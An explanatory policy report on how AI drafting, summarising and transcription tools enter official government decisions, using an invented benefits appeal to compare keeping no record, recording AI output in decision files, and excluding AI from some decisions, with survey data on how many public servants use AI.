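# Tracking incidental AI assistance in official decisions made with office software

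## How AI drafting and summarising enter an official decision

Incidental AI assistance is drafting, summarising, rewriting or searching that an AI tool does on the way to a decision that a person formally makes. It matters most in consequential decisions, which are official decisions that materially affect someone's rights, money, liberty, status or services, or that set rules with such effects. The signatory is the official who signs such a decision and answers for it. The assistance may be slight, such as a tidied paragraph or a two-page summary of a long file, and it often happens in the same programs officials use for email and notes. An institution can therefore find it hard to establish afterwards whether AI contributed to a decision and whether that contribution changed anything.

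British ministries already use AI assistants for ordinary work. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, and found that staff used it most to transcribe and summarise meetings, write and summarise emails, and draft or edit documents. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, found similar uses in its own trial. Its users tended to treat the output as a starting point that still needed a person's editing and judgement. Some officials use the assistant for more than wording. One wrote on the environment ministry's blog (Defra, 2026) that Copilot was "helping me think through what matters". In another post (Defra, 2026), a colleague described using it to catch up on a long thread without rereading everything, and to test whether recommendations were practical.

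### One appeal, from file to letter

An invented case shows where AI tools enter a decision. A benefits agency stops Joan Pell's disability payment because she missed a medical assessment on a Thursday in March. Under the scheme's rules, the payment continues if the claimant had a good reason for missing the appointment and told the agency beforehand. Mrs Pell appeals, saying that she was in hospital and rang on the Wednesday. Her ninety-page file includes the agency's notices, a letter from the hospital and a log of phone calls. There is also a recording of the appeal hearing. On page 61, the call log has a single line for the Wednesday: "Claimant rang, in hospital."

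A caseworker listens to the hearing, reads the file, writes a two-page summary, looks up the rule and recommends a result. A senior officer reads the summary and recommendation, checks the file if anything looks doubtful, and signs. The caseworker then writes to Mrs Pell with the reasons.

AI can enter at any of these steps. A speech tool can transcribe the hearing, and if "I did ring" comes out as "I didn't ring", everyone who relies on the transcript starts from a false admission. Social work already has this problem. Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) describes a rapid rollout of transcription tools there, and BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports a warning from her organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, that inaccurate care records could affect later decisions about people. An assistant can also summarise the ninety pages, look up and paraphrase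 the rule on missed assessments, or draft the recommendation and the letter. Even a request to make a paragraph sound more professional may turn "it is unclear whether she rang" into "there is no evidence that she rang".

Nevada has put most of these steps into one product. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how software transcribes the video hearing, then a Google system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law and recommends a decision, which an appeals referee verifies. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. The agency's director said that neither fault still occurred. Officials expected the system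 to produce a ruling in five minutes and a person to review it in 10 to 30 minutes. A case without AI takes between 10 minutes and several hours, so in the longest cases the referee will probably check the draft more than the case file.

The summary deserves particular attention because it comes early and others build on it. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins argues that once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it and not return to the source. He bases this on his career in policing and investigations and offers no measurements. Mrs Pell's case shows how it could happen, because the senior officer would have no reason to turn to page 61 unless she already suspected a gap.

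### How a language model produces text, and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to estimate what comes next. *Language Models* (2023) explains that, for any input, the model estimates the probability that each word in its vocabulary will follow. The software uses these probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the passage ends. When a caseworker asks for a summary of a file, the file becomes part of the input and makes some continuations far more likely than others. This basic process does not check that the summary covers every fact in the file. A single line on page 61 may affect the wording so little that the summary omits it. The summary may also put a witness's hesitant statement into the firm phrases usual in official letters. If the file doesn't answer a question, the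 model may invent a plausible answer, because that can still be the most likely continuation.

Omissions from a summary are hard to notice because it reads just as well without the missing line. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) examines the results of checks by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews. Forty-five failed because specialists judged them useless for orienting themselves in the case or gave them a low consistency score. The specialists also scored relevance, which covers whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score could not fail a summary. The 45 may therefore not include every summary with a serious omission.

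Reframing changes the weight or tone of facts but leaves the facts mostly intact. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured this in summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews. For most of the models tested, about 15% of summaries changed the framing of the source, for instance from neutral to positive. For one small model, 34.5% did. These models were older or smaller than the ones officials now use, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's rates. In a study closer to casework, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a version of each with the gender swapped, and compared the summaries. He tested Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024. Gemma's summaries played down women's needs more often than men's, while Llama 3's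 showed no gender difference on any measure. Two tools that look alike to a caseworker can therefore differ in gender bias.

The way an official words a request can also affect a chatbot's answer. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small tests that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran with the kind of request an official might write. In one, a chatbot said the evidence favoured strong AI regulation when it was replying to a centre-left politician's office, and caution when it was replying to a centre-right one. Each email also hinted at the answer its sender would like, and some other tests showed no such reversal. Still, official guidance often advises staff to give a chatbot this sort of context.

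Language models invent information, which researchers call hallucination, partly because of how developers train and grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. Hallucinations have become less common, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

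A Canadian case shows what a hallucination might look like in a decision letter. In February 2026, the immigration department refused permanent residence to a health scientist at McMaster University, saying that her job duties did not match (Powell, 2026). The duties attributed to her included wiring control circuits and building robot panels (Peoples Gazette, 2026), neither of which she had done. According to Moving2Canada (2026), the letter acknowledged that generative AI had supported the processing and that an officer had reviewed the result. The same account attributes the mismatch to a wrong occupation code, a mistake a person could also have made, so the error was probably, but not certainly, a hallucination.

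### Three kinds of tool

Some approved office software includes an AI assistant, such as Copilot. The institution pays for it and controls the accounts, but each user decides what to ask it to do. The caseworker on Mrs Pell's appeal can have it summarise the file, soften a sentence or check a date without leaving the document she is writing.

Staff can also do the same work outside the institution's systems with AI tools it has not approved, usually called shadow AI. The caseworker might paste part of the hearing transcript into a personal ChatGPT account and copy the answer back. The institution itself then has no record of the exchange, even if the underlying model is no worse than the approved one. The training organisation Apolitical points out that many employees hesitate to disclose such use, and that their organisations often cannot see where or why it happens.

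An institution has far more control over a summariser it sets up for one task, because it chooses the input, the instructions and the point in the process where the output appears. The Home Office's asylum tool turns an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the official deciding the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists in the pilot read every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that caseworkers across the asylum system have had the tool since April 2026, and identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is now old.

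The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in parts of the UK, uses AI summaries that cite the source document for each point. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, notes that the system attaches the summary to a case when the caseworker first opens it. He adds that a summary could miss a whole page of evidence and still pass the automated checks, because those checks compare the summary with the passages the system retrieved.

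These tools overlap. A DWP compliance officer built a casework assistant in a few hours by "vibe-coding", which means describing the program to an AI that writes the code. Government Transformation's *DWP casework assistance tool wins civil service competition* (2026) reports that the assistant won £50,000 of development work. The official on the Defra blog made something similar but smaller by loading a Copilot notebook with documents that gave it the background to her work.

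### Use, carry-over and influence

Use, carry-over and influence are separate facts that are easy to confuse. Use means that AI was part of the work on a case. Carry-over means that its output reached the decision document. Influence means that the decision would have been different without the AI.

If the caseworker asks Copilot to summarise Mrs Pell's file, finds the result vague, deletes it and writes her own summary from the pages, there is use but no carry-over. If the senior officer reads the whole file and decides to refuse the appeal, and only then does the caseworker have an assistant draft the letter, there is carry-over without influence. Most of the letter's sentences may be the assistant's, but the officer had already made the decision. An AI summary does influence the decision if it omits the call log on page 61 and the senior officer, relying on it, concludes that Mrs Pell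 gave no notice and refuses an appeal that the officer would have allowed had she seen the log.

A tool's output can influence a decision even when none of its text is carried over into the document. The caseworker who deleted the vague summary might have read it first, seen no mention of a phone call, and never opened the call log. Mrs Pell would then have lost because of the summary.

Let D₁ be the decision the signatory made with AI assistance, and D₀ the decision the same signatory would have made on the same file without it. The assistance influenced the decision if D₁ and D₀ differ. For a benefit, the comparison must include the amount and the start date as well as whether the benefit was granted. Because D₀ is counterfactual, nobody ever observes it in a single case.

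Researchers can get round this by comparing groups, as the Home Office pilot partly did. In its first phase, 60 decision-makers had the asylum summaries and 15 did not, and quality checkers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups. This is reassuring about quality but does not measure influence, since two officials can reach opposite results on a close claim and both pass a quality check. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, though the numbers were too small to test every group of claimants. To assess influence, the evaluators relied on interviews, in which no user felt that the summaries had affected a decision. Users can report what they read and how much they trusted it, but they are poorly placed to say what they would have decided without the summaries.

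### No single system to inspect

Much of the public argument about AI in government has concerned systems that score or decide cases, such as DWP's Advances Model. According to Counsel, the barristers' magazine, this machine learning tool gives a risk score to people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. Many critics think DWP has disclosed too little about such tools. But the model has a name, one purpose and a threshold, so an auditor knows what to ask for and can compare the people it flags with the people it passes. DWP's own analyses made this comparison and found disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. A simpler tool in DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* gives each incoming letter one of nine labels, and anyone with a stack of letters could test whether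 the labels are right.

Mrs Pell's appeal offers no single system to test. Her case might have passed through a transcription service, Copilot and a chatbot on someone's phone, each with its own records or none. There is also no fixed purpose to test against. The assistant that summarised her file may have written up a team meeting an hour earlier, and its accuracy on meetings is weak evidence of its accuracy on call logs. A summariser built for one task is closer to the Advances Model, because the institution can sample its output, but even a perfect score for its summaries would not show what officials do with them.

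Finally, a person signs the decision, and ministers rely heavily on this. Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, told Parliament that DWP does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment, and Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, called the Home Office summariser "an aid to case working" whose users must still read all the evidence. Both statements concern who decides, which is also central to many legal tests for automated decisions. They do not establish what material the signatory had, or how far she resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, draws a similar line. Its *Question Period Note* rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", while the McMaster scientist's letter described the AI as supporting "application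 processing".

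## Three views of what institutions should do

Under the signatory view, AI assistance is the business of the person who signs the decision, and the institution keeps no record of it. Many public bodies do roughly this. Archivists and some privacy regulators hold the records view, that AI output should be kept on file when a decision rests on it. Several courts and campaign groups hold the exclusion view, that officials should make some decisions without AI at all. Institutions often mix these views.

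### The signatory answers for the text

The judiciary of England and Wales states the signatory view unusually fully in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Judges are personally responsible for material issued in their name. They must always read the underlying documents, but they don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. On those terms, they may use generative AI as a secondary tool, for example to summarise a long text. The guidance discourages them from using it for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify. They should also discuss AI with the clerks and assistants who use it on their behalf. New Zealand's judges need not disclose their use of a chatbot either, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, which compares the rules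 for judges in several countries.

Ministries take a looser version of the same position. In 2026 Patsy McGlone, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, asked ministers whether their departments had used AI to help draft legislation or policy. The infrastructure department replied that it holds no information on individual use (McGlone 2026, *AQW 45093/22-27*). It had given Copilot Chat to all staff and the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot to 109 of them. The minister said that officials remained responsible and that all written material went through review and final approval. The First Ministers' department was more willing to describe its own use. It had drafted and refined briefings with approved tools, which it said support human decision-making and do not replace it (McGlone 2026, *AQW 44967/22-27*).

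The Scottish Government's *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector* (2026) describes generative AI as generally "an operational matter". The government held no record of ministers advising any public body on the subject since November 2022. eolas Magazine describes an Irish department that encourages staff to generate content and ideas with Copilot Chat and does not record exactly what they use it for.

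General guidance for staff mostly concerns what an official should do before using AI output. Apolitical summarises the advice to British civil servants as keeping sensitive data out of the tools, treating answers as potentially misleading and verifying them. In October 2023, the department responsible for child protection in the Australian state of Victoria gave its staff two main rules. They had to be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and they had to assume that anything they typed into a public AI tool could become public. An official can follow all of this advice and leave no sign in the file that AI was involved.

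One argument for stopping there is that officials have always signed text that somebody else drafted. The senior officer in Mrs Pell's appeal relies on a caseworker's summary and is still responsible for the result, though nobody notes which sentences came from a template or a colleague. Under Canadian guidance quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, a judge may not delegate a decision to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program. If the same rule applies to all three, there needs to be some further reason to require a special file note for the computer program.

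The caseworker and an AI assistant differ in at least one relevant way. If the caseworker leaves the call log out of the summary, the officer can ask her why, and she may remember. An AI assistant asked the same question will generate a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with why the log was left out.

Supporters can also argue that the quality of a decision matters more than who wrote it. A letter that wrongly says Mrs Pell gave no notice is just as wrong whether a caseworker or Copilot wrote it, and checking the decision against the file would catch the mistake in either case. The check would also catch mistakes from shadow AI, even if the caseworker never admitted using it. This is probably the best argument for the signatory view, because a disclosure rule works only if staff are honest about their tools.

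Tracking also has drawbacks, and the first is the difficulty of deciding what counts as AI assistance. The Northern Irish infrastructure minister pointed out that Google and Bing now include AI features as standard. The Canadian Judicial Council lists translation, grammar checking, speech recognition and legal research among everyday judicial tasks that already use AI. A duty to record every contribution would therefore cover much of an ordinary working day. A caseworker with forty files would probably start pasting the same sentence into each, and readers would soon learn little from it.

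Recording may also encourage concealment. The Commission heard that judges in Victoria worry about their privacy and reputations if their AI searches and prompts become known. Apolitical cites research on staff who use generative AI covertly when the benefits seem to outweigh the risks of disclosing it. In April 2024, the Victorian department emailed nearly 900 employees who had visited ChatGPT's website to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. This is weak evidence of concealment, because people often ignore emails from head office, but it suggests that asking staff about their use reveals little.

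Much depends on what "ordinary checks" means. Under the English guidance, the signatory reads the underlying documents, and a senior officer who did that in Mrs Pell's case would find the call on page 61. The only check promised in the Northern Irish reply is that someone reviews the written material. An officer could carefully review a refusal letter, improve its wording and approve it without learning that the call log existed. The stricter check deals with a bad summary but uses up much of the time the summary saved, so an institution that bought the tool to save time will be tempted by the weaker check.

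### AI assistance belongs in the decision record

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* applies the same rules to a record whatever technology made it, a premise that supporters of the signatory view would accept. An agency keeps a routine financial report for the same period whether a project officer or an AI assistant wrote it. But the guidance is stricter about decisions. If an agency relies on AI output to support a decision, and the output contributes significantly to the final record or provides evidence of the decision, the agency should keep that output as it would a major draft.

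An agency may also need to keep the prompts and source material. Where staff accept AI text as final without checking it, the record's metadata should show that AI generated it. Most output does not need this treatment. For instance, an agency can delete Copilot's draft transcript of a routine meeting once the formal minutes are on file. The archive also advises that an agency that needs the prompts as evidence but cannot keep them should consider whether AI is appropriate for the job at all.

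Other public bodies set the threshold lower. King County (2026), the local government for the Seattle area, tells staff that using generative AI creates records, and that if the use relates to county business, these are public records subject to retention rules and public disclosure. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* requires full and accurate records, including those made with AI, to show who created them, when and why.

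Some courts add a duty to tell the public. Colombian judges and court staff must disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tools they used and how, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's comparison. California asks judges only to consider disclosing AI-generated content that they provide to the public. UNESCO has drafted guidelines under which judges would put a chatbot's words in quotation marks and cite the tool. The judgment would then carry its own provenance record, showing which parts came from which person, source or tool. Quotation marks would identify a paragraph that AI drafted, but not an AI summary that the judge read and never quoted.

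Hopkins proposes a more thorough scheme for records that may affect someone's rights, services, benefits, care or legal status. An organisation would keep the original source and the unedited AI draft. Version history would show who accepted, changed or rejected what, and key statements would link to the source. Staff would also log serious corrections as near misses, as other safety-conscious workplaces do with accidents that almost happened. Hopkins does not oppose AI drafting, and he accepts that administrative overload is real. But he argues that organisations should treat such drafting as making a record, with the care that implies, rather than as office automation.

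The main reason for all this work is that someone may later have to reconstruct how the decision was made. Suppose Mrs Pell challenges the refusal. The letter says she gave no notice, but not where that belief came from. If the AI summary is on file, a reviewer can compare it with the call log and find the omission in a few minutes. Without the summary, the senior officer can truthfully say she considered everything in front of her, but the reviewer cannot know what that was. Apolitical calls this a responsibility gap, because officials remain accountable for decisions that others cannot reconstruct.

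Records also help the affected person know what to contest. Without them, Mrs Pell may spend her appeal arguing that a hospital stay is a good reason, which the agency never doubted, when the problem is a line missing from a summary. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), from the state's information commissioner (OVIC), includes an invented example. A teacher uses AI to generate an email to a pupil's parents from her notes, dislikes the tone and generates it again. The second version expresses a different opinion of the child, and she sends it. The parents find out about the AI only because they object to the opinions and ask who wrote the email. Under Victorian privacy law, as OVIC interprets it, generating personal information about the child counts as collecting it, so the school should have given notice.

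Disclosure alone may not be much use, however. The health scientist whom Canada refused permanent residence learned from her letter that generative AI had supported the processing, but not which words or findings came from it, so she had grounds for suspicion and nothing specific to correct. Hopkins similarly says that logging AI use internally is not enough if nobody can later separate the machine's wording from the reviewer's.

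The argument about shared errors is the strongest objection to the signatory view. A faulty tool may make the same mistake in hundreds of files, whereas human drafters make different mistakes. Suppose Mrs Pell's agency discovers in June that its assistant has been dropping one-line entries from call logs since March. If the agency recorded which appeals relied on the assistant's summaries, it might have to reopen 400 files. Without those records, it can only reopen all 10,000 appeals it has decided since March or leave them all alone. Good quality sampling might show that refusals were overlooking phone calls, but it could not identify the other files where the tool was used.

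Hopkins warns that a weak tool will look reliable if careful caseworkers repair its bad summaries without recording that they did so. He wants organisations to count how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject the output altogether. Under the signatory view, those repairs show that the system is working, so no one has a reason to count them.

Record-keepers disagree about how much institutions should do. In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued a memo to federal agencies titled *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the memo, using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. That is close to the Australian position.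 But NARA treats some uncirculated preliminary drafts as non-records, and it applies the retention rule for reports to a final report written with AI, because "The fact that AI was used is secondary." It also allows agencies to destroy some records that serve only to create a later record, once the later one exists. If an agency put Mrs Pell's summary in that category, it could delete the summary as soon as the letter was written.

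Any test based on reliance can also miss influence when nothing from the AI output carries over into the decision. Mrs Pell's caseworker deleted a vague summary, but the summary had led the caseworker not to open the call log. The Australian guidance lets staff delete output that they used only for reference and that did not contribute to a final record. NARA's example of a probable non-record is preliminary AI research for a white paper by an employee who then changes topic and uses none of it. Both rules make sense for their intended cases. But they rely on officials to recognise at the time that a summary has influenced them, and a caseworker who had noticed the effect would probably have opened the log.

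### Some decisions should be made without AI

In October 2026 Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend the two generative AI tools it uses in asylum work, the interview summariser and Asylum Policy Search. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style tool for finding information about country conditions and policy, and all asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025. The group argues that whether someone can find refuge is among the most serious decisions a state makes about a person. It adds that both tools write new text and can filter, reframe or omit facts, that claimants do not learn that AI summarised their case, and that nobody independent has inspected the tools. It also considers the Home Office's own quality checks inadequate.

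The group runs a campaign called "Ban AI in immigration decisions", but its recommendations are more conditional than the name suggests. It asks for an independent audit with published findings, and for no AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and full compliance with the law and human rights principles. If the Home Office did all of this, it could in theory switch the tools back on. Much of the demand is therefore the records view with the added condition that the tools stay off until the evidence exists.

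OVIC imposed a ban in 2024, after a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report about a young child. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the report counted a doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys, although the father had reportedly used it for sexual purposes. The error did not change the outcome, but OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were too great to manage by policy and guidance alone. It ordered the department to forbid child protection staff to use generative AI tools and, until 5 November 2026, to block a list that included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly.

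OVIC's newer guidance, from June 2026, covers more of the state's public bodies but fewer tools. Staff should not use publicly available generative AI to formulate decisions, make assessments or carry out other administrative functions that may have consequences for individuals. This rule would bar Mrs Pell's caseworker from using a free chatbot, but it would not settle whether the caseworker could use the agency's Copilot, because separate guidance covers tools that an organisation buys for its own secure environment.

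Courts differ on how judges may use generative AI. The Supreme Court of New South Wales tells judges not to use it to formulate reasons, to analyse evidence beforehand, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. The state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal, which reviews many decisions by officials, has based its guidelines for members on the court's. In Victoria, the Supreme Court bars generative AI from judicial decision-making but lets judges and staff use approved tools for summaries, chronologies and proofreading, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. Judges there must still read or hear the evidence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission had recommended a similar distinction between making decisions and supporting them.

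The two states disagree about the kind of help at issue in Mrs Pell's appeal. A rule like New South Wales's would keep the AI summary from the person deciding, while one like Victoria's would allow it and rely on that person to read the file as well. In practice, the Victorian rule is hard to distinguish from the strict version of the signatory view.

Some arguments for excluding AI rest on principle. Victoria's Supreme Court has told litigants that it does not use AI for decisions or the reasons given for them, because AI does not reason or follow a process specific to the case. The claim that AI does not reason becomes harder to defend as models improve. The UN's expert on judicial independence reports that judges have raised a different concern, which is that AI could subvert the right to a trial by a human judge. More accurate AI summaries would not give someone who values that right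 for its own sake a reason to give it up.

Irish government departments have a narrower ban. Civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from journalists or from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. The rule seems to go back to advice that the National Cyber Security Centre issued in June 2023. The finance minister told parliament in Dáil Éireann's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the advice was not to use generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or letters from the public, or to help design or draft government policy. His department followed it and used no AI tools at that time.

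Other Irish policy is much more permissive. The Journal reports that national guidelines for the public service list policy analysis and content generation among the tasks that AI can support. In May 2025 a minister told parliament that his department's updated policy encouraged greater use of generative AI, with research, first drafts and "supporting decision making" among the likely uses, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (2025). The combination is a little odd, because a department could keep AI out of its answer to a TD about a grant scheme and still let AI help decide who gets the grant. The rule usefully protects what government tells parliament and the press about its work, but it gives no special protection to people whose money or status is at stake.

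Malcolm Byrne, a TD named as the first chair of parliament's AI committee, questioned departments about AI in January 2025 and complained of "an abundance of caution" in their replies, The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025) reported. He hoped that new civil service guidelines would change the departments' thinking, and he wanted AI to take over mundane tasks so that staff could spend more time on policy. A ban on AI also has drawbacks for the public. If AI could have shortened Mrs Pell's wait by two months, keeping it out of her case does her some harm.

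A more basic objection is that an institution cannot check a ban without some form of tracking. When a TD asked in 2024 about AI in official correspondence, the state airport company, daa, replied in *Dail Question No* (2024) that it did not use AI for parliamentary answers and was not aware of its use in other correspondence. Many institutions could honestly give this careful answer while their staff used AI every day. The child protection department in Victoria had more information because it kept audit logs, a software system's automatic records of who did what and when. But these showed only which employees had opened ChatGPT's website on a work device, not what they typed or copied out. OVIC concluded that the department had almost no visibility of how staff used such tools.

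OVIC evidently saw the difficulty, because along with its ban it required the department to scan regularly for new tools to block and to report to the regulator every six months on whether the measures worked. Even so, the list left out AI features inside common search engines, and a block on the department's network does not apply to personal phones. The Kerala High Court in India combined the two approaches more directly. Its policy forbids district judges to use AI to reach any finding or judgment, and requires courts to keep a detailed audit of every AI use, including the tool used and the human check, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. In New South Wales, judges should require their associates and researchers to disclose when they use generative AI.

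Supporters of exclusion can fairly answer that public bodies have many rules they cannot fully police, including the rule against gossiping about a case at home, and that few people would scrap them for that reason. A flat prohibition is also easier for a hurried official to follow than advice to weigh the risks. OVIC criticised the department's original guidance partly because it listed clear dos and don'ts and then weakened them by telling staff to do their own risk assessment.

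The objection is also much weaker against a tool built for one task. The Home Office could turn off its asylum summariser and know that it was off, though it would be less sure that caseworkers with a fifty-page transcript and a deadline had not started using another tool.

### The facts in dispute

Evidence about outcomes will not settle whether people have a right to a human judge. Most of the other disagreements depend on facts that institutions could investigate, such as how common incidental AI assistance is. If only a few officials use it on consequential decisions, a ban would disrupt little work, and a log of each use would be short enough for someone to read. If most officials use it several times a day, a ban would disrupt ordinary work and a complete log would be enormous. Governments often choose a policy without knowing which is true. In Ireland, a civil liberties group says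 it is unknown how widely public bodies use algorithmic systems (McNally, 2026, *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*).

The value of these records also depends on whether AI drafts and summaries change what officials decide. If officials reach the same results with AI as without it, most of the records would show only a change in how documents are written. Even small shifts in decisions would make the records more important if they ran in the same direction. If a summariser changed one close case in fifty from approval to refusal, each official signing the decisions would notice almost nothing. Across 10,000 close cases, though, it would cause 200 refusals, all of them wrongful if approval would have been right.

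All three views depend to some degree on human review working. The signatory view relies on it entirely, and Victoria's Supreme Court relies on it when it allows summaries. OVIC's guidance includes an invented case in which an official has a public chatbot write a report on whether a prisoner should get parole. He does no evaluation of his own and recommends refusal. His supervisor notices that the reasoning is flawed and rewrites the report. OVIC presents this as a narrow escape, while someone who trusts ordinary checks would call it a success. Which reading is right depends on how often real supervisors notice such flaws, and an invented case cannot show that.

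Both the records view and the exclusion view depend on AI assistance leaving traces. If approved software saves prompts and answers automatically, an agency can preserve the important ones with little work from staff. If there are few traces, or the document's wording is the only clue, both record-keeping and a ban rely on officials to report their own AI use.

Existing rules may already decide part of the argument. If the law on automated decisions covers a refusal that rests on an AI summary, the agency may be legally required to tell Mrs Pell about the summary. If the law stops applying once a person signs, the agency has much more freedom to choose whether to tell her. Rules on public records also vary. An AI draft that an official never sends to anyone may be a public record in a county office in Seattle but not in a federal office nearby.

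## How many officials use AI, with and without approval

In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 21% said they used it daily or several times a week. The first figure was 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% a year later, Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. Use has probably grown since 2025. In February 2026, half of the 23,717 US employees Gallup surveyed across all sectors used AI in their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

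Gallup's public-sector figure covers government employees in general, many of whom never decide anyone's case, and combines approved and unapproved tools. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a survey for Thomson Reuters' *2026 Future of Professionals Report* in which about 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in all industries.

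Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and governments, and Butler's article recommends that agencies adopt carefully vetted tools, so the company gains if agencies worry about unapproved ones. The 27% may still be right, but Butler gives neither the number of government respondents nor the wording of the question. Dividing 27 by 43 also wouldn't show that most AI use in government is unapproved, because the two surveys asked different groups at different times, and "government professionals" probably do more desk work than public employees as a whole.

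### Surveys of civil servants

The Association of Higher and Civil Public Servants, an Irish union for senior civil servants, published a survey of its members in May 2026. Almost half of the respondents used AI at work at least weekly, and just over a quarter used it daily, according to The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026). The union doesn't sell AI, but it does have an interest in how AI affects its members' jobs. Almost half of its 4,500 members responded, which is a good rate for a survey of this kind but still leaves a lot of room for error. The share of all members who use AI weekly could be anywhere from about a quarter, if none of the non-respondents do, to about three quarters, if all of them do.

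*Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) drew on a survey of members of the FDA, a British union for civil service managers and professionals. The Fabian Society, the think tank that published the report, puts the number of respondents at 2,067. According to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, nearly two in three had used AI, and nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative tasks such as managing meetings. That leaves about 130 respondents who had used AI for anything more, though a caseworker could easily describe summarising Mrs Pell's ninety-page file as an administrative task.

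The British government's staff survey included questions about AI for the first time in autumn 2025. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 57% in the science and technology department, but only about 22% at DWP and at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. DWP and HMRC make enormous numbers of decisions about individuals, so AI may be less common where consequential decisions are most common. But the question measures time saved, so an official who used AI every day and saved forty minutes a week would have answered no. Even so, if respondents were typical of HMRC's 66,000 staff, more than 14,000 people there were saving at least an hour a week.

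### Licences and trials

The British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. It gave licences to 20,000 employees, with at least 1,000 in each participating organisation, according to the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). DWP, HMRC, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice took part. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Some of the work involved individual members of the public. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* describes how staff at Companies House, which registers businesses, drafted replies to routine queries, and how DWP work coaches tailored advice to jobseekers.

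The numbers are now much larger. Horton (2026), in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, reports that by April 2026 HMRC was rolling out 29,000 Copilot licences and preparing to switch on AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. Other figures for HMRC differ because they measure different things. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* says the department had invested in 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 during 2026. Staff must complete a 90-minute training session before they get a licence. The Accountant's *HMRC expands AI skills drive* reports that 25,549 employees had been trained on Copilot. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reports that NHS England, which runs the health service in England, began giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff in June 2026.

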